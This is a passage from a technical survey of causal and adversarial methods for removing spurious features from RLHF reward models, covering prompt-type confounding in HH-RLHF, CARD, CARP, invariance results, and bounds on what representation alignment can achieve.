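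| 0.7 | 0.12 | 9,000 | 60.6% | 62.3% | +1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 6,000 | 58.6% | 61.3% | +2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 3,000 | 56.3% | 58.9% | +2.6 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 53.8% | 53.5% | −0.3 |

The method seems to need both an informative proxy and crossed examples, but the proxy becomes more informative as crossed examples run out. At low match rates, there is little training pressure on the encoder to hide prompt type. At 0.6, hiding it completely would raise the adversary's best possible loss only from 0.67 to 0.69, compared with a rise from 0.33 to 0.69 at 0.9. At 1.0, the pressure is strongest, but there are no crossed examples to show how either head should score the other kind of prompt.

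Multiplying the bits by the number of crossed examples gives a rough measure of this trade-off. The products are 0, 350, 1,070, 1,670, 1,590 and 0, and the largest occurs where the gain is largest. There is no theoretical reason for the gain to follow this product, and six results can't confirm that it does, but the pattern suggests trying the method when crossed examples are scarce but not absent.

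The gain at a match rate of 0.5 needs another explanation, because the objective carries no information about prompt type at that rate. The most likely one is that the penalty acts as regularisation and reduces overfitting. With limited data, the adversary can learn accidental links between particular texts and objectives, and reversing its gradient discourages the encoder from keeping the details that identify those texts. The accuracies fit this explanation, since both models were right on 72.2% of the crossed training examples, but the Adversarial model did slightly better on new ones.

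Regularisation explains the results less well at a match rate of 0.9, where the Adversarial model also fitted the crossed training examples better than Multihead did (67.2% accuracy against 64.5%). If regularisation adds about 0.8 points at every match rate, the proxy accounts for the remaining 1.8 points at 0.9. A builder could check this by giving the adversary shuffled objectives, which would keep any regularising effect but remove the information about prompt type.

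The Adversarial model reduced the effect of confounding but did not eliminate it. Its accuracy on crossed examples fell by 4.8 points as the match rate rose from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 6.6 points for Multihead. The penalty did not appear to reduce accuracy on matched examples, where the Adversarial model scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than Multihead at every match rate.

### Why a perfect proxy did not help

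At a match rate of 1.0, the objective and prompt type are the same variable, so the adversary has a perfect label, but this doesn't rule out the faulty representation $s = d \times t$ from the two-by-two example. The adversary may be unable to detect $s$ because it can be independent of prompt type, and the reward loss doesn't penalize $s$ because it fits every matched example. Below 1.0, the reward loss penalizes $s$ on crossed examples, and the adversary makes it harder for the encoder to use prompt type in other ways.

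The adversary also penalises real causes that differ between the two groups of examples, such as response quality in HH-RLHF, so too high a $\lambda$ can do harm. Choosing a good value is difficult. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar kept the version of each model that did best on 6,000 validation examples with the same match rate as the training data. At a match rate of 0.9, about 600 of these were crossed, and at 1.0 none were. A builder who chooses $\lambda$ by accuracy on such a set will mostly pick the value that suits matched examples. A small, separate set of crossed examples would be a better guide.

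### What a surrogate can identify

The Adversarial model does not guarantee that the encoder will keep the causal features and drop the rest. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to provide this guarantee in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that a set of hidden features generates each text, and that no two combinations of features generate the same text. The builder has a surrogate $S$, a recorded variable such as response length or the presence of a phrase. The features statistically dependent on $S$ form the spurious set $Z_S$. The largest set of features independent of $S$ is the "bias-free" set $Z_C$.

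Their theorem gives a condition under which a model can recover $Z_C$, up to a recoding that loses no information. Every event that depends at least partly on the spurious features, such as "the response is polite and long", must differ in probability between at least two values of $S$. The proof is by contradiction. The learned representation is independent of $S$, so any event defined by it has the same probability for every value of $S$. If the representation depended on spurious features, some of those events would too, and under the condition their probabilities would have to differ.

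This condition is stronger than it looks. In the two-by-two example, let the surrogate be the objective, and consider the event $s = 1$, which occurs when an ordinary prompt gets a detailed response or a red-teaming prompt gets a brief one. If half the responses are detailed, this event has probability 0.5 under both objectives, so the condition fails and the theorem doesn't exclude the faulty representation. If 60% are detailed and the match rate is 0.9, the probability is 0.58 for helpfulness labellers and 0.42 for harmlessness labellers, so this event no longer violates the condition.

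The condition can't hold exactly when the features are continuous and the surrogate takes only a few values. Suppose the surrogate indicates whether a writer tends to be brief or wordy, and the two groups' response lengths follow bell curves of the same width around different averages. A response is equally likely to fall close to the midpoint between the averages in both groups, even though this event depends on length. A theorem of Lyapunov's shows that such an event always exists. Recovery may still be possible in practice, because the proof needs the condition only for events that the learned encoder can define.

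### Ng and colleagues' method

Ng and colleagues train their reward model, which they call CARD, in two stages. The first stage trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a text into a vector and reconstruct the text from it. The encoder is based on BERT and the decoder on GPT-2, both small by current standards. The vector has one part for $Z_C$ and another for $Z_S$, and the loss is

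$$\text{reconstruction error} \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S)$$

The middle term keeps the vector for a text $T$ close to a learned distribution, which may vary with $S$ only for the spurious part. The last term measures statistical dependence between the bias-free part and the surrogate, and takes the place of an adversary. The second stage discards the spurious part and trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the rest.

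On simulated data with known features and a binary surrogate, the encoder recovered the bias-free features well but not completely. The true and recovered bias-free features predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83.

The researchers then planted one shortcut in each of two text data sets. In the sycophancy data, the user offers an answer to a question, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." appears mostly in preferred responses. The concept data is made from shoe reviews, and the reward model has to prefer the correct label for each review. In the training set, positive reviews are about colour and negative ones about size. The tests varied how often the shortcut held, and the table gives each model's accuracy at the frequency where it did worst.

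| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary model on BERT vectors | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary model with a discrepancy penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only trained model that stayed clearly above chance on both tests, but most of the improvement didn't come from discarding the spurious part of the vector. On the concept data, a reward model trained on both parts reached 55% accuracy, against 31% for the ordinary model, and dropping the spurious part added only 5 points. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from compressing the text. Dropping the spurious part had a larger effect on a measure of bias towards the planted concepts, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

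### Real causes that correlate with the surrogate

The method defines any feature correlated with the surrogate as spurious, even if people care about it. If the surrogate is length and complete answers tend to be longer, completeness counts as spurious and the method should remove it. A cleaner measure of length would not help, because completeness would still be correlated with length.

This problem arises whenever the surrogate $S$ correlates with the reward. If the reward depended only on features independent of $S$, it would also be independent of $S$. A correlation therefore means that the features to be discarded include at least one real cause of the reward.

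In the sycophancy data, for example, if users offer right and wrong answers equally often, 80% of the responses with the planted phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness is therefore correlated with the surrogate, so an encoder that met the definition exactly would discard some of the information that the reward model needs. CARD's accuracy of 63% suggests that its encoder kept part of that information, which departs from the theory but helps the reward model.

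Prompt type can be an easier case. In the two-by-two example, detail is equally common under both objectives and only its value to the labeller changes, so detail is independent of the objective and the encoder can keep it. A builder planning to use the objective as a surrogate should check whether the features that matter, such as accuracy and fluency, are about equally common in both groups. In HH-RLHF, response quality differs between the two groups.

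### Using differences between labellers

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for data with no surrogate. It requires several labellers who pay attention to different features. Suppose one labeller's reward depends on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5. The theorem gives conditions under which a model can recover the features they share, 3 and 4.

The shared set equals the bias-free set if we also assume that every labeller cares about all of the bias-free features and that no spurious feature influences every labeller. A bias towards long answers does no harm if some labellers lack it, but if they all have it, the method will keep it because it looks the same as a real preference in the data.

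The other conditions are also demanding. Each labeller's reward must be a weighted sum of the features. An interaction, such as an ideal length that depends on the task, meets this condition only if the encoder already represents it as a single feature. The labellers' weights must differ in as many independent ways as there are features, which requires at least as many labellers as features. The theorem also assumes that each labeller's numerical reward is observed, but preference data contain only choices, often with no record of who made them.

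Even if these conditions held for HH-RLHF, the method might discard features that a builder wants. It would keep coherence, because workers judging helpfulness and workers judging harmlessness presumably both dislike incoherent replies. But whether a response helps someone commit a crime might matter only to the workers judging harmlessness, in which case the method would drop it as an individual quirk, although it is central to a harmlessness score. Applying the method separately to the labellers for each objective would avoid this, but the labellers in each group also share a prompt type, so the method could treat a habit that comes with that prompt type as a real preference.

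Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate, so there is no experimental evidence yet that the version based on differences between labellers works on text.

### Splitting the representation without a confound label

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, from January 2026, describes an encoder that needs neither a surrogate nor the labellers' identities. It divides the representation into a "causal" part of 128 numbers, which the reward head reads, and a "non-causal" part of 512 numbers, which it doesn't. Besides the adversary described earlier, training applies three pressures:

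- The causal part must predict people's choices.
- Both parts pay a penalty for the information they carry.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the language model's original vector.

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's model, the adversary removes information about the objective from the representation that the heads use. Here it instead removes information about the *reward* from the part that the reward head ignores, so only the penalty on information discourages shortcuts in the causal part. A shortcut that predicts people's choices well may remain there despite the penalty. The adversary could even push such a shortcut into the causal part, because it removes the shortcut from the non-causal part while the decoder still needs that information.

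The experiments suggest that this danger is not always serious. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on the altered data. In the test data, they added it to preferred and rejected responses equally often. An ordinary reward model averaged 59.2% on the helpful and harmless parts, 11.4 points lower than when trained and tested without the phrase. The factored model averaged 70.6%, a fall of 1.7 points.

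In the same test, accuracy fell to 67.3% without the adversary and to 46.0% without the penalties on information. Removing only the penalty on the *causal* part lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on HH-RLHF, but by an average of 4.1 points on four other data sets. The adversary therefore helps in practice, although it isn't clear why removing reward information from an unused part should make the used part more robust.

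In mathematics, the factored model's average reward also varied less with solution length than did the average rewards from two methods designed to control for length. Its standard deviation across groups of solutions of different lengths was 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for the other methods. A model that ignored its input would show little variation, so the researchers also changed the final answer in correct solutions to a wrong one. The factored model lowered its reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model.

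On the original HH-RLHF data, the factored model was right on 69.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 75.2% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 67.4% and 73.8% for an ordinary model. All of these examples are matched, so the gains could come from better use of prompt type, and the results don't test for this. The model also doesn't take the objective as input, so it can't reverse its ranking when the objective changes.

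The paper's identification theorem does not fill this gap. It assumes that the learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment. The training loss has no term that enforces this, and the method uses no environment labels.

### Rebuilding the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces CARP, a method that rewards responses for reflecting what the prompt asked for. CARP does this instead of removing shortcuts, and it measures the match by how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from the response.

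The decoder receives a sparse description of the response, computed from the activations of Llama-3-8B, and predicts the same model's vector for the prompt. The researchers trained it on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The four responses differ in style but address the same request, so the decoder should learn to rely on the request. The squared error of its prediction, $s(x,y)$, is low when response $y$ contains a lot of information about prompt $x$.

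The error then enters the Bradley-Terry loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

To see the effect, define $f = r + ks$. The loss is then the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for $f$, so a sufficiently flexible model learns the usual reward for $f$. The reward that the builder keeps is therefore

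$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k\,s(x,y)$$

or the ordinary reward minus a penalty for straying from the prompt.

The published settings make this penalty very strong. With $k$ at 64,000 for the larger model, a difference of 0.0001 in error counts as much as a reward difference of 6.4. If two responses have equal rewards and the preferred one's error is 0.0001 higher, the comparison has only about 1/300 of its usual influence on training. In one published example, a flattering rewrite raised the error by 0.0054, 54 times that difference. In the second of the two passes through the data, when the penalty applies, CARP may therefore almost ignore many comparisons where people preferred the response that reveals less about the prompt.

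The decoder detects padding and flattery. Given an original response and a longer or more sycophantic rewrite, it assigned the lower error to the original in 87.7% of cases. The error alone did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, at 48.7%. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds information that preference labels don't contain.

The table shows results on RewardBench for reward models based on two sizes of Gemma 2:

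| Category | 2B, ordinary | 2B, CARP | 9B, ordinary | 9B, CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 54.8% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning | 66.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| Safety | 83.2% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| All comparisons | 72.5% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 86.8% |

CARP improved the overall result at both sizes, but the gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose $k$ by its performance on the same benchmark. It did worse on safety at both sizes. Lu and colleagues explain that the right response to a harmful request often differs from what the user asked for, so the decoder can treat a refusal as off-topic and a dangerous answer as relevant.

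They limit the damage by switching off the penalty when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one. Without an effective limit, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 65.7%, almost 18 points below the ordinary model's. The limit recovered most of that loss.

CARP could conflict with Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary if both were used in a single model, because CARP strengthens information that depends on the prompt and the adversary removes some of it. The theory behind CARP also assumes that style is independent of the prompt, so that stylistic differences average out across responses. This assumption fails for stylistic habits tied to a type of prompt. If all four responses to a harmful request refuse it in similar words, the refusal wording doesn't average out, and the decoder can learn to associate it with harmful requests.

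Lu and colleagues did not test CARP on crossed objectives either. Its penalty favours relevant answers whatever the labeller is judging, so its effect would probably differ between objectives. On responses to an attack, favouring the answer that addresses the request should often be right when labellers judge helpfulness and often wrong when they judge harmlessness. A builder who has recorded the objective behind each label could apply the penalty to the helpfulness head alone and measure the effect on red-teaming prompts with helpfulness labels.

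## Why aligning representations can fail without confound labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary aligns representations by training the encoder to produce outputs with the same distribution whichever objective the labeller had. They took the idea from research on treatment effects, where it is called balancing. That research, along with work on fairness and on transfer between data sets, points to four ways alignment can fail even when training goes well. The data may not show which features are spurious. The encoder may discard causes of the label along with the confounder, or compress texts where the objectives disagree most. In a harm detector, full alignment can make accurate predictions impossible.

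### Two explanations for the same data

Invariant risk minimisation requires a record of which environment each example came from. Some later methods try to infer the environments from the examples instead. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this can't work without further assumptions.

Their counterexample has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label, each of which is either 0 or 1. The data come from two equally common environments, but nobody recorded which example came from which. The mixed data look like this:

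| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two processes produce exactly these shares. In one, $X_1$ causes the label and matches it 75% of the time in both environments. $X_2$ is a noisy copy of the label that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. Both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples. In the other process, $X_2$ is the cause and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while $X_1$ is the noisy copy, with match rates of 80% and 70% in the two environments. The averages are again 75% and 85%, so the table is the same.

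More data of the same kind would only reproduce the table. Recording which environment each example came from would identify the cause, because it is the feature whose relation to the label stays constant across environments. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that a mixture containing spurious features always has another explanation with different causes.

The experiment testing this used coloured digits, where $X_1$ is the digit's shape and $X_2$ its colour. The cause was shape in one data set and colour in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

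| Method | Environments recorded | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL uses an ordinary model to infer environments, assuming that the model has mostly learned the spurious feature. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so EIIL discards it in both, which is correct for only one of them. Training accuracy was similar in the two cases (72.5% and 74.0%), so it did not reveal the failure.

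Applying such a method to preference or harm data relies on the same assumption, that the easiest feature to detect is spurious. This may work for prompt type, which is easy to detect. But whether a request asks for something dangerous can also be easy to detect, and a harm score needs that feature.

### What can replace environment labels

Lin and colleagues' method uses an extra recorded variable $Z$, such as the date or place of collection. A small network sorts the examples into groups using $Z$ alone. The training loss includes a penalty that measures how much better a separate classifier for each group would do than the shared one. Training adjusts the sorting network to maximize this penalty, and the encoder and shared classifier to minimize the total loss. This pushes the encoder to drop features whose relation to the label varies between groups.

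The method identifies the causal features if $Z$ meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains after learning the variables listed, $X_v$ the causal features, $X_s^k$ any one spurious feature, and $\rho(Z)$ a grouping based on $Z$. The first condition is that, for every grouping,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

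so $Z$ adds nothing to what the causal features already reveal about the label. The second is that, for each spurious feature, some grouping satisfies

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge c > 0$$

so that the feature's relation to the label changes between groups. Lin and colleagues show that the method fails if either condition does.

The first condition excludes any $Z$ that directly affects the label or results from it. This appears to rule out the labeller's objective as $Z$ for a single pooled reward model, because the objective directly affects which response the labeller prefers. For a harm score, the month of collection could serve as $Z$ if the share of role-play among harmful requests changed over time while the labelling rule stayed the same. If every harmful request in every month used role-play, the second condition would fail.

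Ordinary records can partly replace the missing labels. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, using data in which smiling was correlated with gender. In the worst test condition, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy, and invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0%. Their method, which used no gender labels, reached 47.6% with one other recorded attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. The seven included youth, blond hair, eyeglasses and high cheekbones. Smiling may itself make cheekbones more prominent, so the data probably don't meet the first condition exactly.

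In a land-cover task, using location as $Z$ gave 66.1% accuracy on a new continent, while using climate gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate's direct relation to land cover, which breaks the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% with no additional variable. Such methods can therefore work despite the impossibility result, but their success depends on assumptions that the examples alone can't confirm.

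### Causes lost in compression

Even if a builder knows which groups to align, the encoder may discard information needed to compute the score. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, study this problem in methods that compress a patient's record into a vector and then predict the outcome with and without treatment. If the vector omits a confounder, patients with the same vector are no longer comparable. The researchers call the resulting error representation-induced confounding bias.

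The earlier example of 20 heart patients shows how balancing can remove information about a confounder. A larger share of the transplant patients were in critical condition, so an encoder that retains this information gives the two groups different distributions, and balancing pushes it to discard the information. The groups then look alike, and transplants again appear to raise the death rate.

Reward models with two heads have the same structure. The text takes the place of the patient, the objective takes the place of the treatment, and each head predicts the choice under one objective. Take the earlier example of compliance and refusal at a match rate of 0.9, but suppose that prompt type now really does affect preferences:

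| | Helpfulness labellers who prefer compliance | Harmlessness labellers who prefer compliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Red-teaming prompts | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Learned when the encoder hides prompt type | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

The helpfulness head is trained mostly on ordinary prompts and the harmlessness head mostly on red-teaming prompts. Without labels for prompt type, the heads overstate the disagreement between the objectives. The learned difference is 64 points, which is larger than the true difference for either kind of prompt and above the average true difference of 40.

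The encoder can safely discard noise and features that affect only which treatment a patient receives. Discarding a feature that affects only the outcome makes predictions less specific to the individual but doesn't confound them.

An invertible representation, from which one could reconstruct the original input exactly, avoids the problem. Two inputs can then share a vector only if they are identical, so conditioning on the vector is the same as conditioning on the full input:

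$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a,\, \Phi(X)=\Phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a,\, X=x]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the encoder and $A$ is the treatment. An invertible encoder can't hide anything from an ideal adversary, which could reverse the encoding and work from the original text. It can only make the information harder for a limited adversary to use. It also loses much of the benefit of compression, which makes it possible to learn from limited data.

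### Bounding the damage

For encoders that are not invertible, Melnychuk and colleagues estimate how large the bias could be. They compare the odds of treatment given the full record with the odds given only the vector $\phi$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma(\phi)} \le \frac{P(A=1 \mid x)}{P(A=0 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(A=0 \mid \phi)}{P(A=1 \mid \phi)} \le \Gamma(\phi)$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, the vector keeps everything in the record that predicts treatment, and there is no hidden confounding. A larger $\Gamma$ means bias is possible, and they use it to compute the lowest and highest treatment effects compatible with the data. Because the full record is available, they can estimate $\Gamma$ instead of guessing it, as analysts must when a confounder is missing from the record.

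In the compliance example, the odds that a labeller is judging helpfulness are 9 to 1 after an ordinary prompt and 1 to 9 after a red-teaming prompt. Given a vector that hides prompt type, the odds are 1 to 1, so $\Gamma$ is 9. The formulas then give a range of −9 to 80 points for the average difference between the objectives. This range contains the true value of 40, but it also contains zero, so it can't show that the objectives differ. At a match rate of 1.0, $\Gamma$ is infinite.

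The bounds measure how much information about the objective the encoder lost, but not whether that information mattered. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove prompt type, because $\Gamma$ would also be 9 if prompt type had no effect on preferences and the encoder was right to drop it.

Bounds on a treatment's effect can improve decisions by identifying cases to leave to a person. Melnychuk and colleagues tested networks on simulated treatment decisions based on images of handwritten digits. A network without balancing chose the wrong treatment in 11.2% of cases, and one with strong balancing did so in 31.7%. When the strongly balanced network made no decision where the bounds included both benefit and harm, its error rate on the remaining cases fell by 10.3 percentage points. But the same procedure raised the error rate of a moderately balanced network by 19.3 percentage points.

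Balancing did help in a smaller data set based on a study of 747 infants. For networks that compressed each record into five numbers, it reduced the error rate from 3.2% to between 1.8% and 2.3%. When there are few examples, a modest bias can be worth accepting to reduce random error.

### Compression where the objectives disagree

*Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains when that trade is likely to be worthwhile. Training an encoder to predict outcomes spreads out patients whose outcomes differ, which makes small differences between them easier to use. Balancing draws patients together, especially in regions where nearly everyone receives the same treatment (low overlap), because those regions contribute most to the difference between the groups' distributions. The two effects are compatible only if outcomes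 and treatment effects vary little where overlap is low.

A hospital's habit of prescribing one drug would satisfy this assumption if it affected who received the drug but not how well patients responded. In preference data, the equivalent is a topic that appears almost only in red-teaming prompts and doesn't affect which response people prefer. Making the representations of such texts more similar loses no information about people's preferences.

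Requests for harmful help probably violate the assumption. Crossed data are rarest for these requests, since people who judge helpfulness seldom see them, and the objectives are also likely to disagree most about them. Both kinds of labeller will usually prefer a clear, correct answer to a question about pasta, but the most complete answer to a question about making a weapon may be the best under one objective and the worst under the other. Balancing would then compress the representations of texts on which the two heads need fine distinctions. This is an inference from a theory about treatment effects, and no one has measured it in these experiments.

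The results on HH-RLHF neither confirm nor refute this inference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary improved crossed accuracy by 2.6 points at a match rate of 0.9, so balancing helped overall. But that figure combines harmlessness judgments of ordinary prompts with helpfulness judgments of red-teaming prompts. If the inference is right, the gain should be smaller or even negative for the red-teaming prompts, particularly for openly dangerous requests. Many red-teaming prompts in HH-RLHF are mild, which could hide such a loss in the average.

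Melnychuk and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't depend on the assumption. Their method first uses the full record to estimate each patient's outcome, $\mu_a(x)$, and probability of treatment, $\pi_a(x)$. It then fits a final model to corrected outcomes, with the learned representation as its input. One version of the corrected outcome is

$$\mu_a(x) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{A=a\}\,(Y-\mu_a(x))}{\pi_a(x)}$$

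where $\mathbb{1}\{A=a\}$ is 1 if the patient received treatment $a$ and 0 otherwise. To see how this would work for preferences, suppose an initial model predicts that half of helpfulness labellers would choose the compliant response to some red-teaming prompts, when in fact all of them would. At a match rate of 0.9, one in ten of these prompts has a helpfulness label. Its corrected value is 0.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.5, and the other nine keep the value 0.5. The average is 1.0, which is correct, although the individual values are very noisy.

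This correction requires the recorded objective but no label for prompt type, which makes it attractive for preference data. However, it requires crossed examples, because it divides by zero when the match rate is 1.0. The published tests cover treatment effects, and a reward model would need a version for pairwise choices.

On 77 partly simulated data sets, the correction improved on balanced networks in 60% to 81% of runs, depending on the network and the quantity estimated, so balancing was no substitute for the correction. The correction also improved on unbalanced networks in most runs, so these figures aren't evidence that balancing did harm. On the infant data, where the researchers expected the assumption to hold, balancing again helped. They advise against balancing unless there is reason to believe that effects vary little where overlap is low.

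### A limit from base rates

Harm detectors face a further limit that has nothing to do with sample size or the choice of encoder. Suppose 90% of attack prompts and 5% of ordinary prompts are harmful. If the representation has the same distribution for both types, any detector built on it must flag the same share $q$ of each. Within a type, the error rate is at least the difference between the share that is harmful and the share flagged. Therefore

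$$\text{Err}_{\text{attack}} + \text{Err}_{\text{ordinary}} \ge |0.90 - q| + |q - 0.05|$$

$$\ge 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$$

At least one of the two error rates must be 42.5% or higher. This follows from a theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), which applies to any two groups and any predictor that flags equal shares of both. An earlier bound in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a different measure of distance and guarantees only that the two error rates sum to at least 31% in this example.

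Overall accuracy can stay high despite this problem if one type of prompt is rare. A detector could be perfect on ordinary prompts, flagging 5% of them, and also flag 5% of attack prompts, with every flagged attack harmful. It would reach the bound exactly and miss 94% of harmful attacks. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, its overall accuracy would still be 99.15%.

The limit is weaker when alignment is partial. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two types' representations, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. The errors must then sum to at least $0.85 - D$, so a perfect detector needs $D$ to be at least 0.85. If the two types are equally common, an ideal adversary can identify prompt type from the representation with accuracy $(1+D)/2$, which is at least 92.5% for a perfect detector's representation. Here, a representation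 cannot both support good harm detection and hide prompt type, because harm itself is strong evidence of prompt type.

When label shares differ, better alignment raises the lower limit on the joint error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the stronger conclusion that better alignment then means worse joint error, whatever the algorithm. This doesn't strictly follow, because an encoder that starts out poor could still improve for a while as alignment increases.

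This lower bound is zero for preference pairs if the two responses appear in random order. The label records whether the first or second response won, and each wins half the time for every prompt type, so the label shares are equal across types. For reward models trained on single ratings, such as upvotes, the bound can be above zero if approval rates differ between prompt types.

Alignment can fail even when the bound allows it to succeed. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give an example in which half of each group has a positive label. In one group, inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half is positive. In the other, inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half is positive. A simple rule classifies both groups perfectly. An encoder can align the groups by shifting both onto the interval from 0 to 1, but this puts the positive half of each group on top of the negative half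 of the other. Any classifier that uses the aligned representation then mislabels each point for exactly one group, so its error rates on the two groups sum to 1. The representation $s = d \times t$ from the two-by-two example has the same defect.

### Alignment within each harm class

The natural way to avoid the base-rate bound is to require only conditional independence, by aligning texts that have the same harm label. A detector can then flag 90% of one type of text and 5% of the other. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lower bound disappears under this kind of alignment.

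They train two adversaries, one on the positive examples and one on the negative. The main loss weights the two classes' error rates equally, regardless of class size. They prove that a low error on this measure, together with exact alignment within classes, keeps the errors in both groups low. In their experiments, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on balanced data. On unbalanced data, it was the only method to equalise the groups' error rates, but its overall accuracy was lower.

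Training each adversary requires a group label for every training example. Zhao, Coston and colleagues assume that this label is available in training, though not when the detector is in use. A builder without prompt-type labels can't train the adversaries directly. Using each example's source as a substitute could also remove real differences between kinds of harm, if one source contains mostly malware requests and another mostly threats. Some combinations of prompt type and harmfulness will also be scarce. In the example above, 1,000 prompts of each type would include 100 harmless attacks and only 50 harmful ordinary prompts.

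### Signs that alignment has failed

The clearest sign of failure is that the adversary's accuracy falls to chance while crossed accuracy stays the same or drops. The encoder has then made the objective unpredictable to the adversary without learning features that work for both prompt types. Matched accuracy won't reveal this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's Adversarial model scored 68.4% on matched examples at match rates of both 0.9 and 1.0, but its crossed accuracy was 5.4 points lower at 1.0.

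If prompt types differ in how often they are harmful, an adversary at chance is a warning sign for a harm detector. In the base-rate example, a representation that contained only information about harm would still let an adversary identify prompt type 92.5% of the time. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a similar pattern in experiments on adversarial removal. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling well above 50%, at a level set by the correlation between the main label and the unwanted concept. Accuracy at that level is expected after successful removal but doesn't prove it, and in these experiments the representation still contained the concept.

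The same paper found that adversarial training could make a clean classifier start using the spurious concept. A builder can check for this by applying the planned penalty to a model trained at a match rate of 0.5, where prompt type does not help predict the objective. If rewriting a prompt as another type, without changing what it asks for, shifts the model's preferences more after the penalty than before, the penalty has made the model rely more on prompt type.

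Too much training can also reduce accuracy. In a domain adaptation study, Zhao and colleagues trained digit classifiers on one collection of images and aligned its representation with that of a second. Accuracy on the second collection rose quickly for about ten iterations, then slowly declined, even as accuracy on the first kept improving. A builder who used matched accuracy to decide when to stop training would miss the peak, but plotting crossed accuracy throughout training, or at several strengths of the penalty, would show it.

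Alignment can also remove features that should affect the prediction, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a request asks for dangerous help. To check for this, the builder can train small classifiers before alignment to predict these features from the representation. If their accuracy falls sharply as the penalty increases, the encoder is discarding more than the confounder. A growing gap between the two heads' predictions on the same texts is another warning sign, as the compliance example shows, though it could mean that the heads have learned a real disagreement.

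These checks need some crossed examples or prompt-type labels, and a small set may not be enough. The adversary's gain at a match rate of 0.9 was 2.6 points. Detecting a gain that small at about two standard errors would take roughly 2,900 crossed examples per model if the two models were tested on separate samples, and usually fewer if both were tested on the same examples.

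## Collecting data that separates prompt type from objective

No adjustment or penalty can supply the judgments that are missing at a match rate of 1.0, so a builder has to collect them. Other kinds of data help with related problems, such as response features that always occur together. The options differ in which correlation they break:

| Option | Correlation it breaks | Main cost | Main way it fails |
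|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed labelling (judging each pair under both objectives) | Between prompt type and objective | A second judgment of each pair | One judgment influences the other |
| Random assignment of prompts to labellers | Between prompt type and the labeller's aims or tastes | Labellers judge requests they would never make | Features that go together in the texts still do |
| Controlled edits | Between one feature of a text and another | Writing and checking the edits | The edit changes more than intended |
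| Stated reasons | Between the feature that mattered and those that accompany it | Labellers' time | The reason is wrong or incomplete |

### Judging each response under both objectives

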